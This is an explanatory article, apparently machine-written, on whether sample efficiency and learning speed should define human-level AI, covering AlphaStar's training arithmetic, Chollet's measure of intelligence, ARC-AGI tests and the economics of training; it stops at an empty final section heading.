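# Sample efficiency and learning speed as criteria for human-level general AI

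## What it means to learn faster: data, time and cost

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where a "sample" is one example or one try. It is now a large part of the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. People learn many skills from little experience, while machines have often needed far more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, gives an example from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo has probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, has probably played 50,000 in his life. This raises the question of whether a machine that needs a thousand or two thousand times as much practice to reach human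 skill has matched a human.

AlphaGo was a stronger Go player than Lee Sedol, but whether it could have become strong on 50,000 games is a separate question. Researchers disagree about which of these abilities, strong performance or learning from limited data, belongs in the meaning of general intelligence. The disagreement is partly substantive, but it also arises because "learns faster" can refer to different quantities.

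### Experience, calendar time and cost

One can measure how much experience a learner uses to reach a target, in units such as games, moves, words or hours of driving. One can also measure the calendar time it takes, which is its learning speed, or the money or computation it uses.

For people, data, time and cost rise more or less together, since a person can play only one game at a time. A computer, by contrast, can run thousands of copies of a game at once and pool the results, so a system can get through decades of play in a day. Such a system learns quickly in calendar time, but it needs a great deal of experience and its electricity is expensive. A learning curve plots performance against the experience, time or money used so far. Its shape depends on which of these is measured, and a machine can be ahead of a person on one measure and far behind on another.

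Poor sample efficiency also raises costs. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) attributes the exponentially growing computing needs of well-known game-playing systems largely to the number of samples they required, which left much of the research community unable to reproduce or improve them. It also names self-driving vehicles as an application held back by the need for so many samples. A laboratory can buy more experience when it comes from a simulator, but extra hardware cannot speed up events on a road or in a hospital ward.

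### How machines learn

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In supervised learning, the training program compares the network's output with a known right answer and changes the parameters to reduce the error. If the right answers are a person's recorded actions, researchers call this imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions without being given right answers and receives a reward for good results. The training program then changes the parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the learner.

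*Learning to Play* (2026) gives several reasons why reinforcement learning with neural networks needs especially many samples. The network typically starts from random numbers. The usual methods are "model-free", meaning that they do not predict what an action will lead to, and they must visit a great many situations before they can estimate accurately how good each one is. Researchers also keep each adjustment small so that training is stable and what the network learns carries over to new cases. Methods that plan ahead with a model of the environment need fewer samples, but planning alone cannot cover games in which the number of possible positions grows exponentially, and it does not learn to evaluate a position. Self-play systems such as AlphaGo's successors therefore combine planning with learning, and they still need many samples.

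Large language models can be trained or adapted in several ways. Pretraining is the initial, general training on a very large body of data, usually by predicting the next fragment of text. Further training, or fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained parameters and adjusts them with a smaller set of examples or rewards. In-context learning changes no parameters. The model adapts its output to instructions or a few examples in the input, and the adaptation is lost when that input is removed. Continual learning would mean learning lastingly during use without losing earlier skills, as people do at work. A report that a model learned a notation from a single example is ambiguous unless the process is specified.

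### Total and marginal efficiency

Let *n(K, s)* be the amount of experience a learner with prior knowledge *K* needs to reach skill *s*. Total efficiency concerns *n(0, s)*, the amount needed with no prior knowledge. Marginal efficiency concerns *n(K, s)* for a learner that already knows a good deal, which is the amount needed to learn the next skill.

Total and marginal efficiency can differ enormously. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), hundreds of times what a person reads and hears while growing up. It could then pick up some new text tasks from a handful of examples in its input, so its marginal efficiency on those tasks was fairly good even though its total efficiency was very poor. If pretraining uses an amount of experience *P* and the model then needs a further amount *c* for each of *m* skills, the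 average per skill is *P/m + c*, and the first term shrinks as *m* grows. This saving applies only to skills that pretraining prepared the model for. A task unlike anything in the data may take nearly as much experience as learning from scratch.

Many striking ratios compare the extra data or time one learner needed for a task with the other learner's total. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent sixteen years or more seeing, moving and watching traffic, while a network that starts from random numbers has no earlier experience. The same error can favor the machine, as when someone credits a language model with learning from three examples and leaves out the trillions of words it had already been trained on.

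### What a comparison has to settle

A comparison of human and AI learning speed depends partly on whether earlier learning is counted, what level of skill is measured, and whose learning is used as the human baseline. Learning curves tend to flatten near the top, so a ratio measured at beginner level is a poor guide to the ratio at expert level. The baseline matters because novices, regular players and world champions have had very different amounts of practice.

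A milestone in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* makes some of these choices explicit. The survey asks when AI will beat novices in half of a set of Atari video games after 20 minutes of play. This wording specifies the comparison group, the level of performance and the experience allowed. By contrast, according to the survey, the original Atari-playing network outperformed professional game testers on 47% of games but used hundreds of hours of play. The milestone doesn't specify what the system may know before its 20 minutes begin, and that prior knowledge could account for much of its performance.

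A learner can also improve between tries, without new data. A chess player can go over a lost game in bed. A program can train again on stored experience, or learn a model of a game from a hundred real matches and practise inside that model for millions more. For an engineer with little data and plenty of computers, the useful count is the hundred real matches. The millions of simulated matches also matter to someone who wants to know whether the program learns the way a person does, unless people do something comparable in their heads.

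### A worked example: AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map that each can only partly see. A match lasts about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the game's top league and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

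It first trained by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, taken from the top 22% of players. At ten minutes each, that is about 18 years of play, or twice that counting both players' sides. Twelve learning agents then trained through self-play in a "league" for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, and these later played against humans. The other nine were "exploiters", which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

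How much self-play was that? Vinyals and colleagues give no total in game-years, and the figures in circulation run from 200 to 60,000. Their published rates permit a check. Each of the twelve agents had a learner that processed about 50,000 steps per second, a step being one observation and the action that follows it. The learner used every piece of data twice, so about 25,000 of those steps were fresh. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, who converted AlphaStar's figures in order to compare it with a system of their own at Tencent, likewise have data arriving at half the rate at which the learners consumed it. On average an agent waited 369 milliseconds of game time between observations. Hence:

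12 agents × 25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds of play per step × 3.8 million seconds (44 days) ≈ 420 billion seconds of play ≈ 13,300 years

The average wait may have drifted during training, so the last digits mean little, but the order of magnitude looks sound. What moves the total more is the rule for counting:

| What one counts | Approximate game-years |
|---|---|
| Fresh experience of one agent | 1,100 |
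| Fresh experience of the three main agents | 3,300 |
| Fresh experience of all twelve agents | 13,300 |
| All 192,000 simultaneous matches, had they run at normal game speed | 23,100 |
| All twelve agents, counting reused data twice | 26,700 |

Some arguments about AGI use a figure of 60,000 years, which is far higher than any of these. It is about four and a half times the whole league's 13,300 years of fresh experience, and more than double what the learners processed, even counting reused data twice. Unless another source supports 60,000, 13,300 is the better figure.

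The figure of 200 years comes from a preliminary version of AlphaStar, which played two professionals in matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) quotes DeepMind as saying that this version was trained in a 14-day league in which each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. In an online question session with Silver, Vinyals said that 200 years was the maximum for any agent and amounted to about ten million games. Fortune, in *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019), gave the same figure for the later 44-day run. It was most likely carried over from the earlier version, since the later agents each played about 25 years of game time a day.

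It is not clear which row of the table to compare with a human. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, by AI Impacts, described the January version as a set of agents selected from a tournament in which hundreds of versions played one another. A human professional also improves by playing opponents who have practised for years, and nobody counts those opponents' hours as part of the professional's training. By that reasoning, the fair figure is the 1,100 years of a single agent. But DeepMind also had to generate the opponents' experience, and the main agent would have been weaker without it.

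Even a single AlphaStar agent used far more play than any human could have had. StarCraft II came out in 2010, so someone who had played ten hours every day from its release until late 2019 would have had just under four years of play. A single agent used nearly 300 times as much, and the whole league about 3,500 times as much. The human figure leaves out earlier experience, which for some players included years of the original StarCraft, released in 1998.

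In calendar time, however, AlphaStar learned faster than a human professional. It went from imitation to the top league in 44 days, while a player who took three years to turn professional would have needed 25 times as long. The 44 days exclude the imitation stage and the engineering. The whole project took years, since Vinyals and several of the same colleagues had presented StarCraft II as a research challenge in 2017.

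AlphaStar's training run used 384 of Google's specialised AI chips, for a total of about 400,000 chip-hours, and some 50,000 ordinary processor cores, whereas a human player needs a desktop computer. After training, though, each agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card, and anyone with its parameters could have copied it freely.

AlphaStar also shows how much the comparison depends on the chosen skill level. After imitation alone, the agents rated above 84% of ranked players. After 27 days of league training, or about 8,000 game-years by the same arithmetic, they were in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days in the top 0.15%. Someone who compares learners at the 84% level would count only the recorded human games and find a far smaller gap. Even the final version was not clearly better than the professionals. Its strongest race had a rating of 6,275, compared with about 6,330 for Dario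 Wünsch, a professional player who co-authored the paper.

Learning depended heavily on the human recordings. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with and without human data for ten billion steps, roughly a century of play. The agent trained without it was weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Han and colleagues similarly note that a person learns which unit beats which by reading the instructions and checking in a few matches, whereas their agents needed extremely large amounts of play to learn the same facts.

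Han and colleagues trained their system, TStarBot-X, on roughly a fiftieth of AlphaStar's fresh experience, reusing each piece of data about five times. It won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, though it played only one race on one map and had hand-written rules to help it get past the basics. When they used AlphaStar's training method at the same scale, the main agent settled into one of two early attacks. Better methods and more built-in knowledge can therefore replace much of the practice.

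These figures all cover the initial learning of the skill. How quickly AlphaStar could have adjusted to something new went largely unexamined. Its parameters stayed fixed while it played people. Vinyals and colleagues note that their tests, which used anonymous accounts, did not directly measure how far opponents could exploit AlphaStar under repeated play. When the game's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before testing, the team used the four maps that remained from the old set instead of retraining the system. Human players were also allowed to exclude three of the seven maps, but the team's choice meant that AlphaStar never faced an unfamiliar map in the tests.

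### AGI and transformative AI

Definitions of AGI differ, but they all compare a machine's general ability with a human's. If general ability means performance on a long list of tasks, a system that had gone through something like AlphaStar's training for every task would qualify, however inefficient that training was. If it also includes learning tasks that aren't on any list, the definition needs a learning requirement. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

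Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, usually a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, rather than by how it learns. A learning threshold for transformative AI is therefore a prediction that no system could have such effects without learning efficiently. Evidence about actual work could confirm or refute this prediction. It might hold for jobs where experience is scarce and conditions keep changing, but fail where simulators are cheap or where many copies of one expensively trained system can run day and night.

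So a system could fall short of AGI as Chollet understands it and still transform the economy. Conversely, a machine that learned any skill as quickly as a bright apprentice, but cost a thousand times the apprentice's wages to run, would have a strong claim to general intelligence and might have little economic effect.

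## The view that general intelligence is efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the fullest statement of this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that a machine shows intelligence when it becomes skilled at something new with little built-in knowledge or practice. In his view, skill at a task does not show that a machine is intelligent, because its developers may have produced the skill without giving the machine any ability to learn other things.

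### How developers can buy skill

Chollet reasons that a person who plays chess well must be generally intelligent, since nobody is born knowing chess and the abilities people use to learn it are useful for many other things. The same inference fails for machines. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that chess required the whole range of rational human thought. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using search methods and chess knowledge that its engineers had built in, so the intelligence at work was theirs. What they learned from building it carried over only to similar board games.

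Developers can also raise a program's skill by adding training data, which Chollet illustrates with a lookup table. Suppose a program stores every game situation it has encountered, together with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. If a simulator can generate unlimited situations, the table eventually covers any video game densely enough for the program to play it well. But the added data never improve the program's crude measure of similarity, so it gets no better at handling situations unlike those in the table.

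Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually close to such a table. His main example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet allowed that later deep learning methods might generalise better, but he argued that a high score couldn't establish this unless the tester also knew how much data and built-in knowledge had gone into the system.

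### The definition and its formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Intelligence in this sense is the rate at which a learner turns knowledge and experience into new skills. The measure takes account of what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how far the tasks went beyond that experience.

He distinguishes the learner from the "skill program" it outputs after training on a task, which is a fixed procedure for doing that task. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the learner. On this account, the AlphaStar networks that played on the public servers were skill programs, and the learner was the whole training process that produced them.

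The formula measures everything in bits of information. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description that produces it. One can also ask how long that description must be when something else, such as the learner's existing knowledge, comes free as an input. If the description becomes much shorter, the existing knowledge already contained most of the answer. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is:

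*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Its terms are as follows.

- *θ* is the level of skill at which a task counts as solved, and *ω* is the value that the person doing the measuring places on solving it. Both are choices. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence gives no weight to tasks that have nothing to do with human life.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, with its situations, responses and feedback, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of that course. The sum, Σ, covers only the courses that bring the learner up to the required skill. A learner that gets there in half of its training runs therefore earns about half the credit.
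- *GD* is generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that solves the task, and ask what share of it is still missing when one has both the learner's starting state and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. If nothing is missing, the task requires no adaptation and *GD* is zero. (Chollet's wording at one point describes the opposite share, the part that training does explain, but his equation and his discussion both use the missing part.)
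- *P* is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the learner's starting state already contains. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to it.
- *E* is experience. At each step of training, it counts the relevant information on offer that the learner has not yet absorbed, and then adds up the steps and divides by the length of the solution. Repeating a lesson that the learner has already absorbed adds nothing. Repeating one that a slow learner still needs counts every time, so *E* can exceed 1.

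The average runs over every task in the chosen scope, and a task that the learner cannot learn at all contributes zero.

The formula does not include calendar time, computation, energy or risk. Chollet says terms for these could be added, but he considered information the most useful thing to measure for research at the time. His definition therefore measures sample efficiency, not learning speed.

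### Two learners with equal skill

Suppose the shortest program that plays a game well is 1,000 bits long. Two learners, Quick and Slow, each start with 200 of those bits. Ten different practice matches contain the other 800, with 80 in each. Quick learns each match's lesson the first time. Slow has to see each lesson ten times, so it plays 100 matches. Both always reach the same skill, and *ω* and *θ* both equal 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

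Suppose also that the shortest program that would have won all the practice matches lacks much of what a player needs later. Even with the learners' starting knowledge added, it still lacks 500 of the 1,000 bits, so *GD* is 0.5 for both learners.

A third learner, Preloaded, has 950 bits built in by its developers and gets the last 50 from a single match.

| Learner | Prior knowledge (*P*) | Experience (*E*) | Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) | Score |
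|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Preloaded | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |

A test of playing strength would rank all three equally. By Chollet's formula, Quick is about eight times as intelligent as Slow. The ratio is below ten because the denominator also includes prior knowledge, which is the same for both.

Preloaded's prior knowledge and experience add up to 1, the same as Quick's, so the denominator does not lower its score relative to Quick's. It scores badly because its developers built in so much knowledge that it had little left to work out. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, however well it played.

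Breadth also affects the average. If the scope included a second task of equal value that Quick could not learn, Quick's average would fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

### From a measure of intelligence to a definition of AGI

In the 2019 paper, Chollet says that general intelligence is a matter of degree. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop to test AI on unfamiliar puzzles, uses the human level as its threshold for AGI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The foundation's report on its third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI more fully as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

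This view requires an AGI to learn a wide range of tasks and to learn them efficiently. A machine that could master every human occupation but needed a thousand times as much practice as a person would not qualify, nor would one that could learn any board game in three matches but could never learn to cook.

ARC Prize rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It calls that a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, for the reason Chollet gave in 2019. According to The Decoder, Chollet has since argued that generality means facing any new task and solving it independently, which is different from having been trained for a wide range of tasks.

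Developers cannot easily meet this definition by adding data, which is part of its appeal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, notes this as a distinctive feature, since the definition compares how much data a system needs for a new puzzle with how much an ordinary person needs.

Tests based on the definition are easier to get around, and the foundation's experience supports Chollet's claim that skill can be bought. In the puzzles that make up its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The official scoring uses secret puzzles, but *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer could still prepare for them by having a model invent similar puzzles, checking its solutions automatically, training it on the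 reasoning that worked and repeating this for millions of puzzles.

The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or by design. It points to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the ARC puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it does not show how much that material contributed to the model's score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, concludes more broadly that leading models' reasoning still depends on how well their training covered the subject.

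### Objections to the formula

The example above assumes that the lengths of the programs are known. For a real task nobody knows them, and no general method can find them, because being sure that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, including those that run forever.

Chollet answers that researchers can use a computable approximation. He offers the definition as a guide for research and says it isn't the "one true" definition of intelligence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) likewise notes that one could quantify the same terms in other ways.

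The designers of ARC-AGI-3 did use a rough approximation of this kind to check that their games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. For scoring, they replaced the formula with action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment with the number people need. Chollet's reply therefore works for designing tests. But nobody has used the formula itself to calculate a score for a person or a leading AI model, so any claim that a machine has reached the human level relies on a substitute measure.

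Critics can also object that the scope of tasks is human-centred. Chollet agrees that it is, but defends the choice. The "No Free Lunch" theorem states that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can be good only at some range of problems.

Chollet argues that human intelligence, like physical fitness, has a limited scope. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but very poor at finding the longest one, and they can hardly reason about shapes in four dimensions. Since no intelligence covers everything, a measure of intelligence needs some scope, and Chollet thinks human tasks are the only one researchers can meaningfully assess. He adds that machines might one day have a broader scope than people, or learn more efficiently.

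This seems the right choice for a definition of human-level AI, but it is harder to establish whether any actual test covers the human scope. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet conceded in 2019 that he had not established whether success on his test predicted success at anything else, and called his hopes on that point highly speculative.

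Prior knowledge is the hardest factor to account for. Chollet considers it impractical to quantify fully, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. His tests therefore try to rely only on "core knowledge", which psychologists believe people have from birth or very early childhood. It covers the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals, along with the basics of number and geometry. He admits that the exact list is an open question.

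A pretrained language model starts with far more prior knowledge than this. Chollet's 2019 guidelines say that nobody should use such a test on AI systems that have more prior knowledge than it assumes, and a strict reading would exclude every leading model. The foundation tests them anyway and relies on the novelty of its tasks to make the extra knowledge useless. The Gemini case suggests that this did not fully work for the grid puzzles.

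*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that learning efficiency varies greatly between stages of a learning curve. Chollet deals with this by fixing a skill level before any comparison, though the choice of level may then determine the result.

The same paper objects that the definition encourages researchers to improve learning efficiency alone, at the expense of ability at particular useful tasks. Chollet accepts measuring skill when the task itself is the goal, as when someone wants only a machine that plays chess.

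*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, treats learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet is modest about his definition, so his paper is compatible with this doubt. ARC Prize goes further than the paper by stating flatly what AGI is.

### Sutskever's case from generalisation

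One can hold that general intelligence is efficient learning without using any formula. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now works on superintelligence at his company SSI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). He regards this as their most fundamental shortcoming.

Sutskever compares two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models resemble the first student but with even more practice, because developers collect every competition problem in existence and then generate more.

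Sutskever thinks this may explain why models do so well on difficult tests but, in ordinary use, introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. The explanation is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it.

One objection is that evolution has already done much of the learning for people. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having seen very little of the world. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, and that machines could have one too. He allows, however, that human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume.

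His argument works well against the idea that people inherit knowledge of mathematics or programming as such. It is weaker against the idea that they inherit more basic knowledge that helps with both, such as the sense of number and space on Chollet's list of core knowledge.

Sutskever also questions the usual picture of AGI as a finished system that can do everything. He says a human would not be an AGI by that standard, because every person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel suggests that this means a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agrees.

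They were discussing superintelligence, so this is not quite ARC Prize's definition of AGI. But if even a superintelligence would have to learn its jobs, it makes little sense to require a human-level system to know them all in advance.

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of the AI industry, argues that the capacity to learn is an important part of what "intelligence" means, so a system that learns badly does not deserve to be called generally intelligent. By the essay's deliberately high estimate, a child hears about 105 million words by age four, while language models train on many billions.

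### Skills in a changing world

One argument from late 2025, directed against forecasts of AGI within a few years, holds that learning efficiency should matter even to someone who cares only about performance. When people say that a professional can play StarCraft II, they assume that he can adjust to a strategy nobody has tried before, though he may lose the first few matches. Almost every occupation involves adapting to changes of this sort. A system that performs well on a fixed test but cannot adapt therefore lacks part of the skill, namely the ability to learn from little data.

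If machines need thousands of times as much experience as people, the natural response is to try to supply it through scale. The argument's estimate of AlphaStar's ratio of machine to human experience is more than 2,500, based on a generous 23 years of play for a human professional. With the corrected total of 13,300 years for AlphaStar, the ratio is just under 600, which is still enormous. The argument includes five reasons why scale cannot close such a gap.

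One is physical and draws on a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. He found that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as developers already had would take a million data centres and five times the electricity that the world generates in a year, for a modest gain. This is a serious obstacle to scaling current methods further, but the calculation is weak evidence about what better methods could achieve with the same electricity.

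Another reason is that AI systems could not learn from video nearly as well as they learned from text. According to this argument, an AGI would need to see, and more computing power would not solve the open research problem of learning well from video. This affects when AGI might arrive but has little bearing on whether efficient learning is part of what AGI means.

For many skills, moreover, the data do not exist. Privacy keeps psychotherapy sessions from being recorded, important negotiations happen behind closed doors, and there may be no video of anyone using an obscure factory tool. A learner that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person cannot get enough of them. This argument is strong for any system that learns each skill from scratch, but weaker if pretraining on other material greatly reduces the number of examples each new skill requires.

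Another part of the argument is that models generalise poorly even where data are plentiful and nothing changes. The evidence offered is that language models, despite having about a billion users, had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. This claim is now out of date. *ARC-AGI-3*, which also holds that AGI requires efficient learning, describes a quantum physics result that Steve Hsu published in late 2025 as a novel discovery by an automated system built on a reasoning model. The foundation still maintains that machines are far from producing paradigm-shifting innovations through efficient adaptation, but this is a much weaker claim than that they have no new ideas at all.

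The remaining reason is that conditions change. When they do, old data may be misleading and there has been no time to collect much new data, so a learner that needs a lot of it will always be behind. This is the best of the five reasons because it would hold even if electricity and computers were free.

The argument shows that a system in a changing job must adapt from little data, but it does not settle whether current systems can, and it overstated the case that they could not. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games would be real progress towards AGI. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation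 does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI. It points out that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Their rules do not change in response to the player, whereas a StarCraft opponent adapts.

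## The view that results count, however they were learned

Many people in the AI industry judge a system by the work it can do, regardless of how it learned. The best-known definition of this kind, in OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from April 2018, according to The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

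By this definition, a system could be an AGI however much practice it had needed, provided it then did most jobs better than people with little supervision. Sutskever's imagined 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn anything, would not qualify until it had learned some jobs. Supporters favour this definition because wages, profits and dangers depend on what a system does once it is in use. For example, a program that takes an accountant's work has the same effect on the accountant's income whether it practised on a hundred tax returns or a hundred million.

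The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and the set of valuable tasks shifts as machines make some of them cheap. It also leaves unclear how much learning its definition indirectly requires. Since most jobs keep changing, a system that could not adjust would soon stop outperforming people. Its developer could retrain it whenever jobs changed, but a system that depends on constant retraining is arguably not "highly autonomous".

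OpenAI has not kept to a single wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which could include being better at learning. In *Our principles*, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

Definitions of transformative AI are based only on a system's effects. A system that could outperform people at most jobs would meet the charter's definition of AGI, but it would not be transformative if governments kept it out of use. A system that only discovered cheap sources of energy might transform the world without being an AGI.

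### Training once and using the skill many times

The economic case for ignoring sample efficiency is that a developer pays for training once and can then sell the skill an enormous number of times. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, explains this case in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel thinks that models learn very inefficiently and that their recent progress has come mainly from more and better data. But he asks whether this inefficiency matters for AI companies' two main goals, automating office work and automating AI research.

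For office work, the companies are betting that most of what a software engineer, analyst or accountant does is common enough to train for in advance. According to Patel, at least hundreds of experts for each skill write model answers and marking criteria and explain their reasoning for the companies. Developers then use this material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model attempts far more problems, each hundreds or thousands of times.

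Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent programmer. No employer would train someone this way, because the person would reach retirement age long before finishing and, even if they could finish, could work on only one project at a time. A model can get through the same material in training, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions because many copies of the model can work at once.

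People might also train for much longer if others could copy their skills. It would be worth giving a surgeon a century of practice if every hospital could then have a copy of that surgeon. Machines therefore train longer than people partly because copying makes the extra training worthwhile, although this does not explain why a machine needs so much practice to reach the same level as a person.

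Patel does not think the argument covers every job. He says that how often employees face problems nobody could have trained for is more a question about jobs than about AI research. He thinks such problems come up daily in jobs such as software engineering, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. For jobs like these, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn.

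### The break-even point

Suppose that a developer spends $10 million training a model to do a task, that each use then costs $1, and that a person does the same task for $30. Each automated task saves $29, so the number of tasks needed to recover the training cost is:

$10,000,000 ÷ ($30 − $1) ≈ 345,000

These figures are only illustrative, but $10 million is a plausible amount. Mechanize, a company that sells practice tasks for reinforcement learning, estimates the computing cost of one such task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. If the model makes 64 attempts, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, the task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if it is used in five runs. $10 million would then cover the computing for about 4,200 tasks, with nothing left to pay the experts who write them. Mechanize uses the estimate to argue that AI companies should spend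 more on practice tasks, so it has an interest in a high figure.

The result depends heavily on how often the task comes up and how long it stays the same. The table gives the cost per task over one year, assuming a person would charge $30 each time.

| Case | Training cost | Number of tasks | AI cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task that stays the same | $10 million | 400,000 | $26 |
| Common task that changes each quarter, with full retraining | $40 million | 400,000 | $101 |
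| Common task that changes each quarter, with later retraining at $500,000 a time | $11.5 million | 400,000 | $29.75 |
| Rare task | $10 million | 500 | $20,001 |
| Rare task, with a learner that costs $5,000 to train | $5,000 | 500 | $11 |

People could do all 500 of the rare tasks for $15,000, so automation can save at most $14,500. By Mechanize's estimate, that would pay for the computing on six practice tasks. Training a learner might therefore be worthwhile if it needed a handful of examples, but not if it needed thousands.

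If the common task changes each quarter and requires full retraining, the developer needs 345,000 tasks every quarter to break even, or nearly 1.4 million a year. Learning speed matters here as well as sample efficiency, because this figure holds only if the retrained model is ready on the day of the change. If collecting examples and retraining take six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, people have to do the work in the meantime, and the break-even point rises to about 640,000 tasks a quarter. If the process takes longer than thirteen weeks, the model is always out of date and the developer can't break even at any number of tasks.

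Training a system to do private tasks can be uneconomic even when there are many of them in total. A thousand companies with 500 similar tasks each have 500,000 between them, well above the break-even point. But if every company does the task in its own way and keeps its records to itself, the developer must train for each company separately and can save each one only $14,500.

In general, automation pays when:

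uses before the skill goes out of date × (human cost − cost per use) > cost of data + cost of training

A more efficient learner needs fewer examples, which reduces the cost of collecting data and retraining. For very common tasks, this only increases the profit from automation. But it can determine whether automating rare, private or fast-changing tasks is worthwhile, because those costs may otherwise exceed the wages saved.

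The cost per use should include checking. If checking each result takes $10 worth of someone's time, the saving falls to $19 and the break-even point rises to about 526,000 tasks. Hard tasks may also require a lot of computation every time. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the research institute Epoch AI, responds to Toby Ord by arguing that this burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly.

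Training for a new task may also cost far less than $10 million if the model already knows how to do similar ones. Brendan Foody (2026) claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that businesses can further train a capable open model with a fraction of the resources that leading AI companies need. He gives no costs for this, and he runs Mercor, which recruits experts to train models and sells this kind of help. If he is right, many private tasks could become worth automating without models getting better at learning from scratch. But he told CNA, in *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026), that every company will need to train agents on its own work, which suggests that general training does not yet prepare a model for most particular jobs.

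### Revenue and the cost of training

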